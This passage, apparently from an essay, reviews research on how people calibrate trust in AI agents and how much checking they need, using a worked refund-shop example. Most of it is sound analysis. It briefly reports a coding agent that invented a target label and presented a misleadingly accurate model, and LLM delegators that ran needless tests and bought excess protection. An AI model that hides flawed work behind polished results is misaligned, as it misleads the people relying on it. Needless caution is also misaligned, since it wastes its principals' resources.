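Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025) state the common standard that people should follow an AI's recommendations if and only if they are correct. Guo and colleagues argue that this standard leads to contradictions. In several experiments, people advised by an AI did worse than the AI alone, which suggests that they relied on it too little. Yet most of their lost performance came from accepting wrong advice, which the standard counts as relying too much.

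Guo and colleagues compare people with a rational decision-maker who sees the same information and knows how likely each adviser is to be right in each kind of case. Suppose a clerk makes an initial decision on each refund request, then sees the agent's recommendation and makes a final one. In one month, the clerk's initial decision differs from the agent's recommendation on 100 requests.

| Kind of request | Disagreements | Agent right | Clerk right at first | Clerk follows agent |
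|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 60 | 54 | 6 | 50 |
| Disputed | 40 | 10 | 30 | 20 |

Suppose also that the clerk cannot tell, within each kind, when the agent is right. Of the 50 ordinary requests on which he follows it, he can then expect 45 to be right. Four numbers of correct decisions describe his position:

- The baseline, R₀, is 64. He would get this by always following the better adviser, which is the agent.
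- The benchmark, R, is 84. A rational decision-maker would follow the agent on ordinary requests and the clerk's first decision on disputed ones (54 + 30).
- The clerk's actual result, B, is 66.
- The constrained benchmark, Rᵐ, is 79. A rational decision-maker who had to follow the agent 70 times, as the clerk did, would do so on all 60 ordinary requests and only 10 disputed ones.

Guo and colleagues divide the clerk's loss into two parts:

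Reliance loss = (R − Rᵐ) ÷ (R − R₀) = (84 − 79) ÷ 20 = 0.25

Discrimination loss = (Rᵐ − B) ÷ (R − R₀) = (79 − 66) ÷ 20 = 0.65

The clerk follows the agent too often, since a rational decision-maker would follow it only 60 times. But he loses more by following it on the wrong requests. Learning that the agent handles disputes badly would therefore help him more than a general warning to trust it less.

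Even the rational decision-maker makes 16 mistakes, because he can't recognise the 6 ordinary requests that the agent gets wrong or the 10 disputed ones it gets right. His RAIR is 54/64, or 0.84, and his RSR is 30/36, or 0.83. The common standard would count his mistakes as inappropriate reliance, although he chose the best option on the evidence he had and was only unlucky.

Guo and colleagues used their framework to reanalyse three experiments. In one, Bansal and colleagues (2021) gave people an AI's advice on multiple-choice questions from the LSAT, an American law school admission test. Adding explanations to the advice did not improve people's results, and Bansal and colleagues suspected that the explanations had made people rely on the AI too much. Guo and colleagues confirmed that people followed the AI too often, but this caused only a very small loss in performance. Most of the loss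 came from following it on the wrong questions.

Lumbroso (2026), in *Cybernetic and Epistemic*, similarly concludes that the explanations in that experiment made advice more persuasive without helping people judge whether it was right. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations raised appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another, but they also did not measurably help people tell right advice from wrong.

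In an experiment by Lai and Tan (2019) on fake hotel reviews, the AI was so much better than the participants that even a rational decision-maker would have gained little from their opinions. Guo and colleagues conclude that the experiment was poorly suited to studying whether people and AI do better together. The third experiment, by Fogliato and colleagues (2021), asked people to predict whether defendants would be arrested again. Participants who made their own prediction before seeing the AI's had a smaller reliance loss but a slightly larger discrimination loss.

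The framework also has limits. When every case is different, as with hotel reviews, researchers cannot observe how often the AI is right on identical cases. Guo and colleagues estimated the benchmark from the observed results, which makes it too high, and checked their conclusions with a cruder estimate that makes it too low. The rational decision-maker also knows success rates that participants may have had no chance to learn. A large discrimination loss therefore shows how much better people could do if they knew those rates, but not that the participants reasoned badly. In the refund example, a new clerk might make the same choices as the clerk above because nobody had told him about disputes.

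### When the problem is not settled

These measures require someone to know what a good result is. Benk and Sokol (2026), in *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, argue that this makes calibrated trust too narrow a goal for many decisions people make with AI. They imagine a hiker who reaches a fork in thick fog as a thunderstorm approaches. An AI tool recommends the left path because it is shorter, which is true. The hiker takes it, finds no trees to shelter under, slips on the wet ground and injures his head. He was right to believe the tool about the distance, but we learn little from that about whether he made a good decision. He might have done better to wait, turn back or ask a more experienced hiker.

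Benk and Sokol distinguish small-world problems, where the possible outcomes are known and their probabilities are at least knowable, from large-world problems, where the options, the outcomes or even the person's goals may be unclear. Trust calibration needs a correct answer, a stable standard and a fixed set of options, and a large-world problem may have none of these. An AI might also change what its user wants, and with it the standard by which the user judges the AI. Benk and Sokol add that trusting an AI is only one way to deal with uncertainty. People can also follow a rule or take small steps, for example, and research limited to whether they should accept the AI's advice leaves out these alternatives.

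Benk and Sokol anticipate the reply that a better formal definition would solve the problem, and mention Guo and colleagues' framework as a candidate. They answer that the framework works only once someone has defined the decision, including what each result is worth. This is fair, since the framework needs a payoff for every outcome. But they accept that trust calibration is useful for small-world problems, and an ordinary refund for a broken kettle is close to one.

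A stronger reply is that the hiker's trust was not specific enough. He had good reason to trust the tool about distance, but he used its advice to choose a safe route in a storm. Lee and See's notion of functional specificity covers this mistake, as does the idea that trust concerns a particular "contract". If the hiker had asked what the tool was good at, he would have seen that its advice left out shelter. The story therefore counts only against a crude form of calibration, based solely on whether a recommendation was correct.

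Comparing the alternatives also requires accurate beliefs about the AI. To choose between following the tool, waiting and asking someone else, the hiker needs some idea of how well each is likely to work. Knowing how reliable the tool is isn't enough to make that choice, but a false belief about its reliability could lead him to the wrong one.

This reply does not help a delegator who has not decided what she wants. The shop owner may be unsure whether her refund policy should save money or win loyal customers. Until she decides, many disputed requests have no correct answer, so the agent has no success rate on them that her trust could match. If the agent's weekly reports emphasise speed, she may gradually come to value speed and judge the agent a success by a standard she took from its reports. Better evidence about its performance would not correct this, because she cannot judge how well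 the agent carries out the policy until she decides what the policy is for.

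## How people misjudge agents, and what corrects them

A shop owner who knows what she wants from her refund policy still has to judge how well her agent carries it out. She will rarely have success rates to consult, so more often she goes by what she already thought of AI, a few results she remembers and how polished the work looks. Each of these can mislead her, and experiments give some idea of how much.

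### Old beliefs and slow learning

The same AI model may answer a shop's product questions, settle its refunds and plan its deliveries. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) examines what people believe about such a system as they move from one task to the next. The 240 participants, American adults recruited online, completed three tasks in random order: judging whether sentences were grammatical, planning day trips and answering questions about pictures. Each task had ten items, and for every item participants chose whether to answer it themselves or let the AI answer. The researchers scripted the AI to be right on 30 per cent of the grammar items, 60 per cent of the travel items and 90 per cent of the picture items. After each item, participants saw the correct answer and the AI's answer, then stated how likely the AI was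 to get the next one right.

Participants carried part of their belief from one task to the next. If their belief was 10 points higher at the end of one task, they began the next with a belief 3 to 4 points higher, depending on the statistical model. Suppose the owner would normally expect a new refund agent to be right 90 per cent of the time, but the same model has done 10 points better on product questions than she expected. She would start at 93 or 94 per cent, which is above the 92.5 per cent at which she stops checking. If the true rate is 90 per cent, she loses 1 per request by not checking.

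Some of this carryover may be an illusion. People who are optimistic about AI would end one task and begin the next with high beliefs even if nothing carried over. When Biswas and colleagues compared participants only with themselves, the effect shrank to 0.4 points and was no longer significant. But that comparison probably underestimates carryover. Participants who happened to start the second task with an unusually high belief tended to finish it with one too, then started the third at a more normal level, which looks like the opposite of carryover.

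The random order of the tasks provides better evidence of carryover. Participants began a task about 5 points higher if the AI had been right 90 per cent of the time in the previous task than if it had been right 30 per cent of the time. Differences between people can't explain that gap, although the tasks differed in kind as well as in the AI's accuracy. So carryover seems real but modest.

A model that does one task well is somewhat more likely to do another well, so a person who has seen only the first task has reason to use that evidence. Biswas and colleagues are therefore too strict in assuming that a rational person would carry over nothing between unrelated tasks. The participants' mistake was being slow to revise their old impression once they had results from the new task.

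Bayes' rule determines how far a belief should move after each result. If the starting belief is worth as much as n₀ earlier observations, then after result t the belief should move by (f − m)/(n₀ + t), where f is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, and m is what the person should have believed just before. The researchers estimated n₀ by asking participants what they would believe if the AI's next answer were right and if it were wrong. For example, a participant who started at 60 per cent and answered 64 and 54 would have an n₀ of 9.

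On average, participants moved in the right direction, but only 0.52 times as far as their own answers implied they should. With looser rules about which participants' answers to include, the figure was 0.47 to 0.49. The strictest analysis could use only 3,430 updates because many answers about hypothetical results were inconsistent. Errors in estimating how far participants should have moved would also make them look slower to learn than they are, so the true figure may be somewhat above half.

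Slow learning can make the owner check for much longer than she needs to. Suppose she starts with a belief of 0.89, held as firmly as if she had already seen 100 requests. If the agent then decides 120 requests correctly in a row, her belief should rise to 209/220, or 0.95, and she should have stopped checking after the first 47. If she learns at half the proper rate, her belief reaches only 0.92 after those 120 requests, so she is still checking. She would need 175 correct decisions in a row to stop, which means 128 extra checks at a cost of 3 each, or 384 in total.

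The same slowness can leave a bad agent unchecked. If the owner's estimate is 0.98 and the evidence should lower it to 0.88, she lowers it only to 0.93. She continues to leave the agent alone and gets 4 per request instead of the 5.8 she would get by checking.

People's initial beliefs also vary widely. Participants rated their general willingness to trust automation on a five-point scale, and each extra point went with an initial belief about 8 points higher. Two owners who differ by two points on that scale would start about 17 points apart. If each gave their initial belief the weight of nine observations, seeing the same ten results should reduce the gap to about 8 points. If they adjusted their beliefs only half as much as they should, the gap would still be about 12. Participants who knew more about AI were also more optimistic, so general knowledge of the technology does not guarantee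 caution.

Participants in Biswas and colleagues' study delegated more when they thought better of the AI. The results also support the abstract's claim that self-confidence reduces delegation when beliefs about the AI are held constant, although the introduction says it then makes no difference. For a participant who would otherwise be equally likely to delegate or not, a belief about the AI that is 20 points higher raises the chance of delegating to about 59 per cent, and self-confidence that is 20 points higher lowers it to about 42 per cent.

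The two effects are similar in size, as one would expect if people compare the AI with themselves. But the participants shifted only gradually, whereas someone who always chose the better prospect would switch completely once one estimate passed the other. This suggests that participants often chose the option they rated lower, a mistake that better information about the AI would not correct.

To speed up learning, Biswas and colleagues recommend showing users a running record of results and separate reliability figures for each kind of task, but they didn't test either. *Measuring and Understanding Trust Calibrations for Automated Systems* (Wischnewski, Krämer and Müller, 2023) reviews 96 studies that tried to match people's trust to what a system could do. In one, McGuirl and Sarter found that reliability figures updated during use improved trust calibration more than a fixed figure did.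 In another, by Rechkemmer and colleagues, people given a false reliability figure soon disregarded it in favour of what they saw. This suggests that people can learn quickly when their experience plainly contradicts what they have heard.

### Judging an agent as if it were a person

Someone who can solve a hard calculus problem can almost certainly add two numbers. This kind of inference works well with people, whose skills develop in a familiar order, but AI models can fail at tasks that look easier than ones they have just done.

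Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, collected 18,972 examples of such inferences. They asked people how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly, showed them how it had answered a different question, and asked again. The questions came from 79 kinds of test, including law, mathematics and moral reasoning. For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people did not change their minds. A correct answer about a television comedy, for example, would not affect what they expected in arithmetic. This fits the modest carryover that Biswas and colleagues found between dissimilar tasks, but the risk of misjudgment is greater when tasks look related.

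Llama-2, a Meta model from 2023, calculated an economic quantity correctly but failed at basic arithmetic. It also kept track of footballers who swapped positions, then got an almost identical question wrong. In each case, people who had seen the correct answer became more confident that the model would get the other question right. The shop owner would make the same mistake if she stopped checking her agent's order totals after watching it settle a complicated customs dispute.

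Vafa and colleagues prove that a better model can give worse results. In their example, one model can do only arithmetic, and its user notices this and gives it only arithmetic questions. A second model can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus. Its user concludes that it can do all mathematics and gives it questions in all three subjects. The second model can do everything the first can and more, but it gets a smaller share of its assigned questions right.

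The paper's evidence that this happens with real models is weaker. Vafa and colleagues compared eight models using a score that is higher when people expect success where the model succeeds and failure where it fails, with more weight on failures when mistakes are more serious. GPT-4 scored best when successes and failures had equal weight, but worst, at 0.379, when the weights suited someone who requires 99 per cent confidence before using a model. The much weaker Alpaca scored 0.392 with those weights.

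At that weighting, the score is roughly 1 minus the average probability people gave the model of being right on the questions it got wrong. The researchers' estimates therefore imply that this probability was about 62 per cent for GPT-4 and 61 per cent for Alpaca. With 500 pairs of questions for each model, a gap that small could easily be due to chance. The score also doesn't account for how often a model fails. A strong model might fail on 20 questions in a hundred and a weak one on 60. If people handed over 62 per cent of the questions the strong model fails on and 61 per cent of those the weak one fails on, they would get about 12 wrong answers from the strong model and 37 from the weak one.

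All eight models are now obsolete, and the participants judged unnamed models from single answers to quiz questions. The study is still useful for its central idea, that an agent's value depends partly on whether people can infer from its past successes where it will succeed next. An owner can test simple cases separately instead of assuming that an agent that did well on hard ones will handle them.

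### Mistaking polish for accuracy

Clear, complete work is weak evidence that a person has taken care, and weaker evidence that an AI model has, because a model can write just as fluently when it is wrong.

*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) reports an experiment in which 248 people used an AI agent as a daily assistant. The agent, based on OpenAI's GPT-3.5, wrote a step-by-step plan and then carried it out in a simulation. Its six tasks included paying a credit card bill, booking flights and arranging a television repair, and some of its plans contained mistakes. The researchers varied whether participants could edit the plan and whether they could approve or correct each action before the agent took it. They then asked participants whether they trusted the plan and the execution to give a correct outcome.

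Involvement improved results, because participants could repair faulty plans and fix mistakes in execution, but it did not make their trust more accurate. He et al. suggest that plausible plans misled people into trusting the agent when it was wrong. This explanation is reasonable but untested, since every participant saw plans of the same general kind. Involvement also took considerable mental effort, made people less confident in their decisions and, in some tasks, made the plan worse.

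Participants' trust counted as accurate only if they said yes to a perfect plan or a correct execution, and no to anything else. Someone who trusted an agent with a 95 per cent chance of success would fail this strict test if the agent happened to make a mistake, as they would under the common standard that Guo and colleagues criticise. But the result shows that people can improve an agent's work without learning when to trust it. For example, a shop owner who rewrites her agent's refund procedure may get better refunds and still not know which ones are wrong.

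A polished result can hide a more serious mistake from a user who lacks expertise. In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, Ma, Koedinger and colleagues (2026) watched 20 designers, product managers, software engineers and data scientists spend 30 minutes on a data-science task that a large software company had used in hiring. All of them used the same coding agent, GitHub Copilot running Claude Sonnet 4.6. They had to build a model that predicted which employees would leave the company, using data that, as the instructions mentioned, did not record who had left.

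Without guidance, the agent filled the gap by inventing a label for employees likely to leave, based on some of the same variables it then used to predict the label. The resulting model appeared to be at least 90 per cent accurate, but that figure didn't show whether the model could predict who would leave. The shop's agent would make the same mistake if it marked every customer with more than three refunds as a fraudster, then reported that the number of refunds predicts fraud perfectly. Of the 15 participants who submitted a trained model, 11 had this flaw in their work.

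Participants who delegated more finished more of the task but were also more likely to submit invalid solutions. Experts more often broke the problem into parts and examined the agent's assumptions, and they finished less. Those who trusted the agent more felt more confident, more satisfied and less burdened, but their work was no better. With 20 participants, these are only patterns for larger studies to test. The time limit may also have exaggerated the trade-off between working carefully and finishing, since job applicants had several days for the same task.

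Participants' statements about delegation were a poor guide to how much they delegated, which is a reason for caution about surveys on the subject. In one such survey, *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026) asked 289 American adults about 45 possible uses of AI agents. People who trusted an agent more also wanted it to do more of the task, though many wanted to keep oversight or the final decision. These answers describe what people would like to do, but don't show how many would still read the agent's work after a month of reports with no obvious problems.

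### Visible mistakes

As Wheeler and colleagues summarise it, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) found that people became less willing to rely on an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes, even when it continued to do better than humans. Dietvorst and colleagues named this tendency algorithm aversion. Other experiments found that people gave more weight to an algorithm's advice than to a person's. Part of this disagreement arises because people rely less on algorithms for tasks they regard as subjective.

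A sharp loss of trust after a mistake can be reasonable. Suppose an owner believes, based on 50 requests, that her agent is right 90 per cent of the time. One more success should raise her estimate to 90.2 per cent, but one failure should lower it to 88.2 per cent, a change nine times as large. Failures carry more information in a good agent because they are more surprising. The kind of failure matters too. If the agent pays a refund in the wrong currency, the owner has reason to doubt how it handles other foreign orders.

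There is still evidence that people overreact when a system gets worse. According to Wischnewski and colleagues, when a system's reliability fell from 100 to 80 per cent, people rated it as less reliable than a system that had been at 80 per cent throughout. When reliability rose, their ratings did not rise as much. The lower rating after a fall may be partly sensible, since a system that has just got worse may get worse still. In one experiment, false alarms reduced trust more than missed dangers did, perhaps because people notice every false alarm but may never learn of a miss.

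These findings could still be consistent with the slow learning that Biswas and colleagues found, because that study's estimate averages over successes and failures. People could underreact to good results and still react strongly to bad ones. Vafa and colleagues' data also suggest that people respond more to failures. For a random pair of questions, their fitted model predicts a 46 per cent chance that a wrong answer to one changes someone's belief about the other, compared with 32 per cent for a right answer. But this measures how often beliefs change, not whether they change too much, so it doesn't show whether people overreact to failures.

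How much an owner loses by overreacting depends on what she does next. An agent that is right 95 per cent of the time has about a 90 per cent chance of making two mistakes in a row at some point in 1,000 requests. If this alarms her and she goes back to checking the agent's work, where checks are available, she loses 1 per request, compared with 7.50 if she dismisses the agent and does all the work herself.

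One remedy for disuse is to let people change what the system produces. In earlier research cited by He and colleagues, people became willing to use an imperfect algorithm once they could modify its results. But this doesn't help people recognise which results to modify.

Researchers have also tried to repair trust by having the system apologise, promise to do better or explain what went wrong. Wischnewski and colleagues found conflicting results. In one experiment, apologies restored more trust than denials. In another, promises and explanations worked better than apologies. In two others, apologies had no effect. Esterwood and Robert found that these repairs could make a system seem better intentioned without changing what people thought of its abilities. An apology from the refund agent gives the owner no reason to expect fewer mistakes, so if it persuades her to stop checking, it has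 made her reliance worse. She would learn more from an explanation that identified the kind of request the agent had misread.

### Inattention to systems that rarely fail

Someone who supervises a dependable system tends to watch it less and less, which researchers call complacency. The GPS on the *Royal Majesty* had served the ship's officers well for three and a half years when it failed. Ma and colleagues point out that many AI agents now let users waive approvals and turn off interruptions, which makes the same lapse easy.

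Giving a reliable agent less attention is often correct. Complacency is a mistake when the owner believes she is still checking but no longer catches much. Suppose the agent is right 90 per cent of the time, leaving it alone is worth 5 per request, and attentive checks that catch every failure are worth 6. If her attention slips and she catches only 30 per cent of failures, checking is worth 3.20, less than not checking at all. At this success rate, checks have to catch at least three in four failures to be worth making.

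Inattention also distorts the owner's evidence. If the agent gets 100 of 1,000 requests wrong and she notices only 30, she will put its success rate at 97 per cent instead of 90 and feel justified in watching it even less closely. Her belief may then seem to rest on long experience, although she has stopped making the checks that would correct it.

People who have stopped watching a system may also fail to notice that it has become worse. Wischnewski and colleagues report one experiment in which people were slow to react to changes in reliability, and another in which people with more work relied more on the system. A shop owner will therefore probably check an agent least on busy days, when it has the most to do.

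Okamura and Yamada tested software that warned people when they misjudged an automated system for finding potholes. The warning appeared only when someone relied on the system while its accuracy was low, or ignored it while its accuracy was high. People who saw these warnings did better than people who saw the system's reliability all the time, perhaps because people stop noticing a constant display. But the method requires software that can detect when the system is likely to be wrong. An agent that states the same confidence in its good and bad decisions could not supply the warning.

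An owner without such software could mix some old, deliberately altered decisions into the ones she checks. If she catches 12 of 30, she knows that her checks catch about 40 per cent of failures of that kind. This takes a little time and gives her a catch rate that she couldn't get from the agent's own record.

### Comparing the remedies

Most of the experiments that Wischnewski and colleagues reviewed counted trust as calibrated if people trusted a reliable system more than an unreliable one. This is a low standard. Suppose an owner estimates one agent's success rate at 99 per cent when it is 95, and another's at 94 when it is 70. She ranks them correctly but leaves both unchecked, and loses 9 per request on the second. None of the experiments took place in ordinary working conditions, and few recruited experts. The table is therefore only a rough guide.

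| Remedy | Effect on trust | Effect on decisions or results |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability figures that update during use | Closer to true reliability than with a fixed figure | Better |
| Confidence shown for each case | Often closer | Mixed |
| Explanations | Mixed | Mixed; sometimes harder to spot mistakes |
| Making people assess the system critically | Closer | Less over-reliance, at some inconvenience |
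| Practice before use | Closer | Unclear |
| Apologies and promises | Sometimes restored | No change in perceived ability |
| Human-like appearance or manner | Sometimes higher | No change in behaviour in one experiment |
| Editing plans and approving actions | No closer | Better, with more effort |

Performance records have the strongest case, though it rests partly on reasoning rather than direct evidence. With a written record, people don't have to rely on memory, where slow learning and carryover cause errors. If the record separates results by kind of task, an owner also doesn't have to guess how well her agent handles disputed requests from how well it handles ordinary ones. The evidence for showing people their own or the system's performance after they finish is less consistent. Lu and Sarter found no effect on trust calibration, while several other studies found a benefit.

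A confidence display can improve trust without improving decisions. Zhang and colleagues compared different levels of AI confidence and concluded, as quoted by He and colleagues, that trust calibration alone "is not sufficient to improve AI-assisted decision making". A person who sees a low confidence figure learns that the AI may be wrong, but to decide better she must also know the right answer or be able to find it. The owner can do this for most refunds, but a novice using a data-science agent may not be able to, so the same warning would help him less. Displays can also do harm. In one experiment, unreliable cues led people to trust a system too much.

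Explanations have the least consistent record. Yang and colleagues found that visual explanations helped people calibrate their trust, while Zhang and colleagues found no effect from explanations of individual decisions. In another experiment, explanations helped only when the system was unreliable, which makes sense because a nearly perfect system makes few mistakes to detect. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues found that people who saw more of a model's workings were worse at noticing its mistakes, possibly because they had too much to read.

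Other designs make people think for themselves before they accept an AI's answer. Wheeler and colleagues report that these designs can reduce over-reliance, though people find them less convenient or satisfying. The strongest version, in which the person decides first, is better suited to advice than to delegation. If the owner had to settle every refund before seeing the agent's decision, the agent would save her no work. She could instead do this for a random one in 20, which would cost her about 0.50 per request in lost savings, and compare her independent decisions with the agent's.

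Practice helps in some experiments, and it should include the agent's failures. A new clerk who trains only on requests that the agent gets right will learn to approve everything. Telling people about a system's limits can also help. In a study by Khastgir and colleagues using simulated self-driving cars, drivers who knew more about what the car could and couldn't do trusted it more, whether or not it was very capable, but those with the less capable car had fewer accidents. A rise in average trust therefore doesn't mean that a remedy has failed. These drivers probably knew better when to take over, which a single trust rating would not show.

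Apologies and human-like manners are the clearest examples of remedies that change trust without improving decisions, because neither helps users identify which results are wrong. De Visser and colleagues found that people considered more human-like systems more trustworthy. Jensen and colleagues found that such systems seemed more benevolent but that people's behaviour did not change. A developer who wants owners to rely on an agent more might welcome the first result, but owners should care only about relying on it in the right cases.

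### AI systems that delegate

The delegator may itself be an AI system, such as a model that assigns refunds to several smaller agents. *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?* (Chu and Huang, 2026) tests how well models make these decisions in 324 scenarios. In each, a model works with an imperfect partner and decides three times whether to rely on it, test it, help it or do something else. The instructions state the costs and how the partner's performance can change, so the researchers could calculate which option had the lowest expected cost at each stage, including the value of what the model would learn for later decisions.

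Seven models took the test. The best, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, made the right choice at all three stages in 96.9 per cent of scenarios, and the weakest, Qwen3.8 27B, did so in 56.5 per cent. Some of the mistakes mattered very little. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and GPT-6 Luna got 90 and 91 per cent of their decisions right, but DeepSeek's choices lost less than half as much as Luna's on a scale adjusted for the stakes.

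The models usually responded to evidence in the right direction, and their more common fault was buying too much protection. In one scenario, a model had to choose a contract for its partner. It should have kept the basic contract if the partner succeeded and switched to one that rewarded performance if the partner failed. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 were one step too cautious in both cases, choosing the performance contract after a success and an even more expensive guarantee after a failure.

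Six of the seven models also repeatedly ran tests they didn't need. In 32 scenarios where testing was a mistake, Sonnet 5 tested in 29 and Gemini in 26. One test cost 0.30 and reduced the expected loss by only 0.046. Of the 108 unnecessary tests, 61 had no value even before subtracting their cost, because no result could have changed the model's next decision.

Not every model was too cautious. Claude Haiku 4.5 skipped a test that would have been worth running. For 24 of the scenarios, Chu and Huang also gave the models the exact probabilities that followed from the evidence. This corrected some mistakes and caused new ones. The models that still chose badly had the correct probabilities, so their mistake was in how they used them to decide.

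An AI delegator in a real shop would have a harder job because it would have to estimate the costs and the other agent's failure rate. It might also judge a fluent report too favourably, as people do, which these scenarios did not test. Each model attempted each scenario only once, so the scores do not show how consistently it would choose. If the owner wants a model to supervise her refund agent, she can at least work out the thresholds herself and tell the model when a check is worthwhile, since most of these models got that calculation wrong.

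## Widening and narrowing delegation as evidence comes in

The shop owner can start her refund agent on simple requests, give it more to do as its record grows, and take some of that work back if its results get worse. How much evidence she needs for each change depends on what she is changing.

### Degrees of delegation

A delegator can adjust at least five things separately.

| What the owner adjusts | Narrow | Wider | Widest |
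|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks | Undisputed refunds in the home currency | Foreign currencies too | Disputes too |
| Choice of means | Agent follows fixed steps | Agent chooses its steps | Agent also chooses the remedy, such as a repair |
| Permissions | Agent drafts a decision | Agent pays up to $100 | Agent pays any amount |
| Checking | Every decision | A random one in ten | None |
| Ease of undoing | Payment waits a day | Shop can cancel for an hour | Payment is final at once |

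Tomašev and colleagues distinguish "atomic execution", in which the agent follows a strict specification for a narrow task, from open-ended delegation, in which it sets its own sub-goals. Most real use seems to lie in between. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 sessions with Claude Code, the company's coding agent. It estimates that people made about 70 per cent of the planning decisions, such as what to build, but only 20 per cent of the decisions about how to carry out the plan.

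Because the five are separate, the owner can widen one while another limits the damage. For example, she can let the agent attempt disputed refunds tomorrow if it only drafts them. Widening one at a time is also sensible. If she adds disputes and foreign currencies in the same week and the success rate falls, she can't tell from the overall rate alone which of them lowered it.

### Less review and harder reversal

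The fewer mistakes the owner's checks catch, the higher the agent's success rate has to be. Suppose she will tolerate one uncorrected mistake in 100 requests. If her checks catch nine wrong decisions in ten, the agent needs a success rate of 0.90. If they catch half, it needs 0.98, and if she doesn't check at all, it needs 0.99.

Wider delegation also requires a different kind of evidence. *Trusting Trust in AI Software Engineering Agents* (V, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) compares two uses of an identical patch, a small change to a program. A developer who reads the patch before accepting it will probably notice if it is wrong. If the agent adds it to the program without review, a subtle fault may go unnoticed until the program fails in use, and the same agent will make the next such decision unsupervised. Someone who grants that freedom therefore needs to know how bad the agent's failures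 are and how consistently it behaves, as well as how often its patches are correct. This point needs little more than arithmetic to support it, although nobody has yet tested the paper's conceptual framework.

The owner should require a higher success rate before she stops checking actions that can't be reversed, because she can't undo the harm when they fail. She also can't learn from such a failure without bearing the full loss. If the agent issues a wrong refund that she can cancel, she can narrow its authority and carry on, but a single irreversible payment to a fraudster may cost more than all the agent's earlier successes earned.

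Someone delegating to an agent should keep irreversible actions under review longest. This may take little effort. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined nearly a million tool calls by agents and judged only 0.8 per cent irreversible. But an AI model made these judgements from limited context, and almost half of the actions were in software engineering, where people can undo a good deal. An agent that pays refunds and emails customers would take irreversible actions much more often.

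### Updating from a track record

Suppose the owner begins with a uniform prior, which treats every success rate from 0 to 1 as equally likely. After s successes and f failures, she should expect the next request to succeed with probability

(s + 1)/(s + f + 2)

The estimated success rate is 0.50 before the agent has done anything, 12/13 (0.923) after 11 straight successes, and 13/14 (0.929) after 12. With the usual refund payoffs, she should stop checking above 0.925, so 12 straight successes are enough if only expected value counts. If the agent fails once, she needs 24 successes instead. The stricter 95 per cent bound requires 39 straight successes.

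After twelve successes, she is still far from certain. On the same assumptions, there is a 36 per cent chance that the agent's true rate is below 0.925, and a 5 per cent chance that it is below 0.80. Leaving the next request unchecked is worth 6.43 and checking it is worth 6.29, so she gives up only 0.14 in expected value by checking, and she learns something about the agent. An owner with thousands of requests ahead should keep checking for a while, because she can use what she learns on all of them.

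When failures do more harm, she needs a much longer record.

| Cost of an unnoticed failure | Stop checking above | Straight successes needed from a uniform prior |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.40 | 0 |
| 40 | 0.925 | 12 |
| 400 | 0.9925 | 132 |
| 4,000 | 0.99925 | 1,332 |

If a failure would be irreversible as well as expensive, she has reason to ask for more evidence than the table requires. The table averages over her uncertainty, which is reasonable when she can correct a bad decision after a few failures, but less so when the first failure could close the shop. The successes also have to come from cases where the serious failure could have happened. After 132 correct refunds of $20, she still knows little about how the agent would treat a forged claim for $5,000, so a cap on payments protects her better than a longer run of small refunds.

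A uniform prior gives the agent only a 7.5 per cent chance of being good enough to leave unchecked, which is too pessimistic if most agents of this type do well in similar shops. An owner whose knowledge of those shops is worth eight successes needs only four more successes before she stops checking. But if she has reason to expect a rate of about one half, as firmly as if she had already seen four successes and four failures, she needs 57 straight successes. After 1,000 requests with 970 successes, all three priors give an estimate of about 0.97. The prior therefore matters most for short records and for very high thresholds, where even a long record is short compared with what the owner needs.

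### Two ways to stop learning

An owner who checks every decision learns about the agent from both its successes and its failures. If she takes all the work back or stops checking, she loses most of that evidence.

If the agent gets its first two requests wrong, the owner's estimate of its success rate falls from a uniform prior to 0.25. This is below 0.30, the rate at which delegating with a check becomes worthwhile, so she goes back to doing everything herself. An agent with a true rate of 0.85 would start this badly about once in 44 times, and she would then give up 5.5 per request. If a later version succeeds 95 per cent of the time, she gives up 7.5. Her record will stay at two failures and no successes because she no longer gives the agent anything to do.

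She can escape this by occasionally giving the agent a request and checking the result. By her pessimistic estimate, she loses 0.5 on each trial, so one trial in every 50 requests means an average loss of 0.01 per request. A single success would raise her estimate to 0.40, enough for her to start delegating again.

Wheeler and colleagues found in a survey that people who had already used AI for a task wanted more of that task automated. This could be because people who avoid an agent never discover what it can do, or because people who like automation are the first to try it. The survey therefore can't show how common it is for people to keep avoiding an agent because they haven't seen what it can do.

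Suppose the owner has stopped checking an agent that succeeds 95 per cent of the time, and its success rate then falls to 80 per cent. Her average return falls from 7.5 per request to 0, when she could have 5 by checking. Complaints will reveal few of the wrong payments, so without other evidence she goes on believing the rate is 95 per cent and forgoes an average of 5 per request.

### What spot checks buy

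The owner can keep gathering some evidence by checking a random tenth of the agent's decisions. At 3 per check, this costs 0.3 per request. When the agent's success rate is 0.95, she catches a failure on average once every 200 requests, since 0.10 × 0.05 is 0.005. If the success rate falls to 0.80, she catches one every 50 requests on average. Each failure she catches saves her 40, so at a success rate of 0.95 the checks save 0.2 per request and their net cost is 0.1.

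One caught failure doesn't prove that the agent has got worse, because good agents fail too. Suppose she returns to checking everything if she finds three or more failures in 20 spot checks. An agent whose success rate is still 0.95 has about an 8 per cent chance of triggering full checks, and one whose rate has fallen to 0.80 has about a 79 per cent chance. If she checks one request in ten, however, 20 checks take 200 requests.

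The best rate of checking depends on how often the agent gets worse. The table shows how much the owner loses compared with someone who always knew the agent's true rate, assuming that the agent gets worse after 2,000 requests and that 20 checks are then enough to reveal it.

| Share checked | Lost while the agent is good | Lost before she notices the fall | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 200 | 900 | 1,100 |
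| 20% | 400 | 400 | 800 |
| 50% | 1,000 | 100 | 1,100 |
| 100% | 2,000 | 0 | 2,000 |

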